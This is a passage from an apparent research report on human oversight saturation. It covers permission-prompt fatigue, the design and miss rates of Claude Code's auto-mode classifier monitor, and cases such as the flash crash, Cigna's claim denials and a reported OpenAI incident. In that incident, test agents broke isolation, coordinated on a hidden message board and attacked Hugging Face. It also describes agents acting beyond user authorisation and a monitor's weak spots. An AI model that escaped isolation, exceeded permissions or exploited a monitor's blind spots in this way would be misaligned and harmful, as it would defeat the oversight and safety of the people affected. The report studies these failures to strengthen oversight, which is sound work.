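A third set of evidence comes from public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code changes from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with changes from the three quarters up to June 2026. The data cover between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. By the end, 17% of changes had traces of AI use. The real share must be higher, because contributors don't have to disclose it.

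People reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Nine people each submit ten AI-written changes, and reviewers look at 80% of them. A tenth person submits 90, and reviewers look at 60% of those. The review rate across all changes is 70%, because half of them come from the tenth person. The average of the ten people's review rates is 78%, almost the same as for ordinary code.

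So the gap more likely reflects a few very productive contributors whose work gets less review. It doesn't show that people take less care with a typical colleague's code because AI wrote it. This is still a safety problem, since any unreviewed change can introduce a fault, whoever submitted it. But it calls for a different remedy from companies, because telling reviewers to distrust AI code would do little if a few people are submitting more than their colleagues can read.

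Data from the busiest accounts support this explanation. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had at least 300 changes merged in one quarter, whether or not there was evidence of AI use. In early 2024, people already reviewed only about half of these accounts' changes, and the share later fell below 30%. It fell less, to a typical 40%, in a fixed group of active projects, so part of the overall decline came from a change in which projects were in the data.

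Among the changes that people did review, comments per thousand lines also fell. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-written changes and 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the median contributor's output doesn't measure total output, but it suggests that people kept writing about as many comments as before while the amount of code grew.

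Some of the fall may have less worrying explanations. Automated tools may have fixed small mistakes before anyone could comment on them, and AI may write more routine lines that need no discussion. Companies that develop AI privately may also review differently from public projects.

### Why saturation can go unnoticed

Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more than their overseers can examine, so scrutiny becomes shallow or stops. Reid and colleagues describe it as agent activity overwhelming reviewers' attention, which leads to automation bias and approval fatigue. Adding agents makes it worse because each one adds actions to check and messages to other agents.

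Saturation differs from automation bias, which can affect someone with a single recommendation and all day to read it. Even a careful, sceptical expert can be saturated, because she can't do 1,000 three-minute checks in an hour. If a company responds by training its reviewers to be more critical, the queue may get longer, since critical reviewers take more time.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before AI writes things that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. He knows how his work has changed, but his employer wouldn't see the change in a count of finished experiments.

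Reid and colleagues point out that saturation can exist long before it causes a visible failure. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 contains a serious fault, and a reviewer handles 160 actions a day. If she approves everything without reading it, she will go more than six working days on average before she approves a serious fault. The fault may then take months to cause harm, and until it does, her record looks the same as that of a colleague who reads every request.

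Some of the usual measures even improve, with shorter waits, faster approvals and higher output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official target counted merged changes, so it recorded the faster coding but not the fall in human review. The number of rejected requests isn't much help by itself, since it falls both when agents make fewer mistakes and when people stop looking for them. The experiments on deference showed that reviewers' confidence is no better a guide.

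Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by putting known errors into the stream of requests, measuring how many they catch, and comparing that with how many they catch when they have enough time. If a team finds 18 of 20 planted errors when unhurried but only 8 of 20 on an ordinary afternoon, workload is a more likely cause of the missed errors than lack of skill. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including the subtle kind that people usually miss. The test also can't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

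A company can use the results to limit how many requests each reviewer gets, with a lower limit for riskier decisions. Reid and colleagues say that above this limit, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. It could find the limit by raising the workload in steps until reviewers start to miss planted errors they used to catch. If reviewers catch nearly all of them at 12 requests an hour but only half at 20, the company should set the limit at 12, even if they can clear 20 without a queue.

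## Does approving each action work, and does an AI reviewer do better?

Most of the evidence on whether approval requests work comes from coding agents, because millions of people who use them get requests like the purchasing manager's. When the model proposes a command, such as deleting a folder or installing a package, the harness can hold the command and show the user a permission prompt. The user can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and turn off future prompts for that kind of command.

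Even a modest task can bring dozens of these prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to reorganise one part of a program and gets a separate prompt for each file it writes, each command it runs and each outside service it calls. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that prompts defeat the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

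Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for permission. Many users avoid it by turning the requests off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have at some point switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with no prompts.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for most Claude Code users. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes auto mode as the default on every plan for people who work in a terminal or in the editor VS Code.

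### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment much like the planted-error test that Reid and colleagues recommend. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to write code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

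The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

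Using the classifier and also having a person approve every action would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands that most needed a second check.

They also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may include more who clicked quickly from the start.

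Anthropic was studying its own product and gains when customers let agents run for longer. It doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw or how those commands were chosen. The classifier works from a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, so a test built from those kinds would favour the classifier.

A more basic problem is that the testers weren't working on their own code. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who assumed that nothing in the test environment mattered could sensibly approve almost anything, while developers might be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch more.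 The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a developer at work would catch a dangerous command. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier, and working on their own code seems very unlikely to make that much difference.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own projects, but users chose their mode and may have used each one for different work. An AI model also graded the harm. The percentages could also differ simply because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

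### When approving 97% of requests is reasonable

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but a high approval rate is appropriate when most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Someone who approves 97% would be refusing many harmless requests. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence because it shows what people do when they should refuse.

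The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they at least don't accept everything the agent puts in front of them. A plan comes at a natural break and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user can compare it with what she wanted. A permission prompt shows one technical step, often in the middle of other work.

But the 39% doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step if it appeared in a plan instead of a prompt. A developer may reject a safe plan because it is bad, because she prefers another design, or because she has thought of something to add, and the agent can then easily revise it. People who ask for a plan may also be the ones who want to be involved. To find out whether users would notice danger in a plan, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count the refusals, as it did with commands.

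Checking the plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, several of whom treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work. One said he didn't care what the agent did in between. If the purchasing manager approved a plan to "compare all suppliers on price and delivery", she would still need a way to know whether the agent had compared all of them or only the first three.

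### What developers do instead of reading everything

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts. They trusted the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's work for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when the results were similar. He may have given that agreement too much weight, since different models make many of the same mistakes.

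The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they rarely watched the agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could check, but each shortcut fails in a particular situation. Tests don't catch faults that nobody thought to test for, and developers who trust an agent most in unfamiliar territory rely on it where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

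In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is sensible if the prompt makes dangerous requests recognizable. These answers are self-reported, and the volunteers who gave them may care more than most people about permissions.

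Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from data Anthropic published in February 2026, that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. An unofficial summary at jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions, and adds that the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's own text, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that trust builds gradually. It also points out that manual approval was then the default, so part of the rise in sessions without approvals may come from people changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

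More interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. Experienced users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop an action by refusing it, so they may interrupt more because that is the only control they have left. They have moved from being in the loop to being on it. Interrupting works well against an agent that spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but not against a deletion that takes less than a second. The agent can help by stopping on its own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that on complex tasks Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Such pauses depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure.

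*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents had damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script.

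So in most of the 105 cases, there was no prompt for the user to misread. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to prompts appearing so often that users turned them off. Most users who suffered harm noticed it immediately, but where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people are more likely to post about losing a hard drive than about refusing a command. Mistakes by the model also contributed to 168 of the reported incidents, and weaknesses in the agent's software to 218.

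### How an AI reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the classifier's design. Low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead without review. For other actions, the classifier compares the proposed command with its list of forbidden kinds of action and with what the user asked for. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check blocks the action, the classifier examines it again, reasoning in writing before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

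The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier became worse at spotting unauthorised actions when it also received the agent's text and the results of earlier actions. This fits the Taiwanese recall experiment, where most of the influence on later agents came from the rationale. The purchasing manager, by contrast, may get little besides the rationale.

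The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. This error rate matters for the comparison with people, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command in the experiment. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

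Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten and also block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms. A person who had to handle every block might soon stop taking them seriously, but the agent responds to a block by trying something else. A reviewer that catches 13.6% of dangerous actions would read all 10,000 requests and stop one or two of the ten.

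Outside tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, used requests that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside what the classifier reviews. Ambiguous requests are a much harder test than ordinary use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But the miss rate depends heavily on the test. The classifier does well on actions that are dangerous whatever the user meant, and much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

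For the first kind of action, an AI reviewer is faster than a person, and its attention doesn't fade. It could check all 300 messages in the packaging negotiation before the manager had finished the first page, and it would examine the last message as closely as the first. Companies can also run as many copies as they need, which removes the limit on review capacity that led the software company in He and colleagues' study to let an AI examine most of its code changes.

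### Mistakes the reviewer may share with the agent

An AI reviewer is a weaker safeguard if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. When Anthropic described the design, the classifier ran on one of the company's own models, Sonnet 4.6, and reviewed agents built on other models in the same family. Related models often give the same wrong answers, as the multiple-choice comparisons showed. If an agent misunderstands which database is live, a related model that reads the same instructions may misunderstand it too.

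Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with agents' actions, but Anthropic's results offer a hint. The classifier missed 17% of 52 unauthorised actions that Anthropic's own agents had really attempted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but real cases may also be less clear-cut than artificial ones. The comparison is rough because there were so few real cases.

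Wang and colleagues add that anything able to mislead the agent might also mislead the model that reviews it. They conclude that a model can't be the only safeguard, and write that no system in use relies on one alone. The second claim now needs qualification, because they had examined 21 systems by April 2026, before auto mode became a default. In an ordinary auto mode session, no person approves individual actions, though auto mode still falls back on the user after repeated blocks, and a company can set fixed rules that apply before the classifier runs.

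People and the classifier also make some of the same mistakes. In the experiment with planted commands, 110 of the commands got past both. A reviewer from a different company or a simple fixed rule, such as a spending limit, would probably add more protection than a second tired person or a second copy of the same model.

### When the AI flags an action and a person decides

A company might combine the two by having the AI pick out suspicious actions and leaving the decision to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this by having people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for goals the study had set in advance. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went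 beyond those goals.

One group of 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions, and blocked 59.6% of the seven that were excessive. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The model identified all seven excessive actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. This group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent 120 seconds on them instead of 142. The small difference in blocking could be chance, but adding the model didn't visibly improve protection.

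A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of excessive actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups. Perhaps people felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule.

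These rates measure something different from the much worse 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants saw at most 18 actions, each with a plain description of what it would do. The excessive actions were also milder. Nearly everyone allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the offer. Without that action, the group that reviewed every action itself blocked 68% of the excessive ones, and the group with the model's help blocked 60%. Some of what Yan counts as failures to block may be users accepting help that the day's goals didn't mention, which they are entitled to do.

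This makes it hard to let a machine settle such cases. If the model had blocked all seven actions by itself, it would have scored 100% but refused people many things they would have accepted.

### What the user wanted

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic writes that it tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

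People who don't know the user also have trouble judging which actions are authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers read office tasks and judged whether 106 changes an agent might make were authorised. They reached a clear majority on 78 and chose "unsure" in almost a quarter of their judgments. When they did agree, their answer nearly always matched the researchers'. The instructions alone were therefore enough to settle most cases, but left more than a quarter open.

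Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't settle such cases, because only the user has the missing information. This seems right, but approval prompts may not bring that information out. They also argue that a person who approves an action expresses her intent directly, which is more reliable than having a model infer it. That is true of a rule someone has thought about, such as "only read files in this folder", but hardly true of her fifty-first approval in an afternoon. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference, so a system that learns from them could wrongly conclude that the user wants such actions approved in general.

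It is harder to tell what the user wanted when agents delegate to one another. Inside a sub-agent's session, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while it can still be compared with the user's words, and again when the result comes back. If an instruction to "prefer fast suppliers" came from an agent and not from the manager, the first check is the best chance to notice, because a reviewer further down the chain would see a sub-agent correctly following its instructions.

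For the packaging order, an AI reviewer could confirm that the quantity is 40,000, the price is within budget and the supplier is on the approved list. The manager would pay two cents more per box to avoid depending on a supplier that let her down last winter, but the reviewer couldn't take that into account unless she had said so. She may not think to say so until she sees the supplier's name.

Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes and critical systems themselves instead of leaving them to auto mode. Sending people fewer requests should help them review more carefully, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The requests will also have to make clear what people are agreeing to.

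## What has happened where machines outran the people responsible?

Much more was at stake in four real cases than in tests where researchers plant a dangerous command and nobody gets hurt if the reviewer misses it. In May 2010, trading programs in the United States moved prices faster than anyone could follow. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. In the other two cases, on American health insurance claims and Israeli air strikes in Gaza, people reportedly approved a machine's output within seconds. Only the OpenAI case involves AI agents built on language models, so the other three are evidence about speed and supervision, not about how such agents reason or write.

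### Programs that fed on one another's orders

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

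Bad news about European government debt had already given traders reason to worry, and by 2:30 p.m. the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier large sale, the same group had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time, all 75,000 took about 20 minutes. The people at the fund had made their most important decision before the crash began, when they chose a rule that ignored the price.

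High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up, competing with the fund for buyers. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If the fast traders then passed contracts among themselves until the volume reached 100,000, the program would sell 9,000, although no additional investor wanted any.

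The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. By then, waiting buy orders totaled about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The trading volume alone would not have shown that hardly anyone in the market wanted to keep what they bought.

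### A five-second pause, and then the people left

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, more buyers came forward, and the price began to recover shortly after trading resumed. Few people can have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so the pause more likely helped by giving programs time to reset and buy orders time to arrive.

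The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, which leaves about 40,000 for the six minutes after it, so it sold roughly two and a half times as fast while the price rose as it had while the price fell. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself. Whether anyone was ready to buy must also have mattered.

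Nobody can know whether the price would have turned without the pause. Craig Donohue, the exchange's chief executive, said the pause had helped the market find willing traders at a crucial time, according to Euromoney's *FX news*. He was defending his own exchange's safeguard, but the regulators also concluded that a pause can have this effect.

The pause applied only to the E-Mini, and by 2:45 the trouble had reached individual shares. The sudden fall triggered built-in limits in the programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, and these programs stopped at about the same time. People at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading without knowing why prices were falling everywhere. The data might be wrong, or there might have been a disaster they hadn't heard about. The exchanges might also cancel some trades later and leave a firm with only one half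 of a deal.

Many firms withdrew from the market entirely. Others offered to trade less or at worse prices. Some switched to manual trading but had to limit themselves to a few securities, because people couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

This resembles the information cascade among agents that choose a supplier. Each firm could see prices and what others were doing, but not the reasons behind them. Programs that passed contracts back and forth had helped push the price down, and people then took the fall as a possible sign of catastrophe. It was sensible for a firm that didn't know what was happening to withdraw from the market, but when many withdrew together, some shares had no real buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes, which firms post only because they have to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others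 for $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, although over 98% of all shares traded stayed within 10%. By about 3:00, people had had time to check their data and systems, and most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled the trades beyond the 60% cutoff, so an investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back. Many firms complained about the cutoff and how the exchanges had chosen it.

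The two kinds of pause had different effects. The exchange stopped all E-Mini trading at once and let everyone return together, whereas the firms stopped separately while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares.

The cause of the crash remains disputed. MarketWatch reports that many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it hadn't intentionally disrupted the market. Attention later turned to Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London and allegedly used modified software to place and cancel orders rapidly. doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, quotes the journalist John Bates, who compared blaming Sarao with blaming lightning for a fire. Even if one trader set off the fall, that wouldn't explain why so many shares were left without buyers.

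### Nine days to recognise its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

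The dates up to 13 July below are from their report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers what the company found afterwards.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 (evening) | The first message appears on the main board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents join and send over 1,000 messages. |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins, and the number of messages per hour peaks. |
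| 12 | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down. |
| 13 | Activity on the board drops sharply by the end of the day. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were the likely source. |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and 12 from the first message, to recognise its own agents as the likely attackers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company made the connection after an internal investigation, when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. So contact between people at two companies finally connected the two events.

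In just over five days, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. If a person took ten seconds for each, reading them all would take:

70,000 × 10 seconds = 700,000 seconds, or about 194 hours

One person reading day and night would have fallen behind, since five days and a few hours is only about 125 hours. But five people each reading eight hours a day could just about have kept up, and OpenAI could easily have spared five people. The first 1,000 messages would have taken one person less than three hours to read, and they were on the board more than two days before the attack.

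Ten seconds is optimistic, however, because some of the items were files, and one message that Wijk and colleagues reproduce is a long string of capital letters, abbreviations and underscores that an outsider might need minutes to understand. But a reader wouldn't have had to understand everything to notice that supposedly isolated agents were writing to one another. The volume would have made a full review difficult, but the first problem seems to have been that nobody was watching the board.

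Even the later investigation couldn't rely on people reading everything. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and, besides the messages, about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they add that their data lacked a small part of the activity. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%, but even at 15%, one agent's instructions would have spread well beyond the agents it wrote to directly.

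Until 12 July, OpenAI could presumably have stopped the attack by ending its own tests. The attack faded once many of the runs had ended, though Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at the same time. By 20 July, OpenAI could only limit the damage and try to prevent a repeat.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour behind the attack had first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Both articles draw on OpenAI's own report. The outside investigators can't confirm or correct this part of its account, because OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they read were from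 7 July or later.

OpenAI also says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had a monitor that could have caught the attack but wasn't using it to stop these agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were operating under reduced safeguards. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim about the guardrails either, since they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

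OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text written by the investigators, Wijk and colleagues. They say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the LessWrong forum found these terms far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for letting them in so early and sharing over a thousand unredacted records. They also admit that they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing.

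### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match, the system sends it to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

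At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that having doctors review each denial by hand would be inefficient and would require hiring many more doctors. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. One doctor had 121,000 denials in two months, or about 40 hours of work at the average speed.

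Cigna introduced the system because a proper denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the claims themselves, so the company had often just paid such claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list and estimated that this would deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. For these claims, a 1.2-second review replaced payment without any review and made refusal cheap.

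Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in late 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim in early 2022 as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial in April because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, although doctors find a deficiency by testing for it. In late June, an independent reviewer found that the test was necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case, so extra time alone didn't correct the mistake.

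Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If the rest pay the bill or give up, the company won't learn how many of those denials were wrong. ProPublica doesn't give an error rate either. The doctors signed too quickly to have examined the claims in any detail, but that doesn't show that most of the denials were mistaken. They didn't catch any mistakes the list may have contained, so their signatures did no more than allow Cigna to send patients a letter signed by a doctor.

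Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It rejected the claim that its doctors deny requests without examining them, and said the system speeds up payment by approving matching claims automatically. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) added that PxDx covers a small number of relatively cheap procedures. It also told ProPublica that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Patients can still be billed. Ron Howrigon, another former executive, found the company's explanation hard to believe, because Cigna had been paying these claims before the system existed.

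Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the federal court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Courthouse News, Judge Dale Drozd wrote that counting a decision as a doctor's because a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the health plan's wording. The ruling did not decide whether the patients' allegations are true. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their requests, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

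In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Former employees describe a computer that compares codes with a list, which is much simpler than a language model. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Twelve days later, a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) noted that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In it, the two sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October to argue that they should represent a wider class. The trial was then set for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

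### Twenty seconds for a target

Reporting on the war in Gaza describes similar approvals with far higher stakes. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system, Lavender, that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds approving each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

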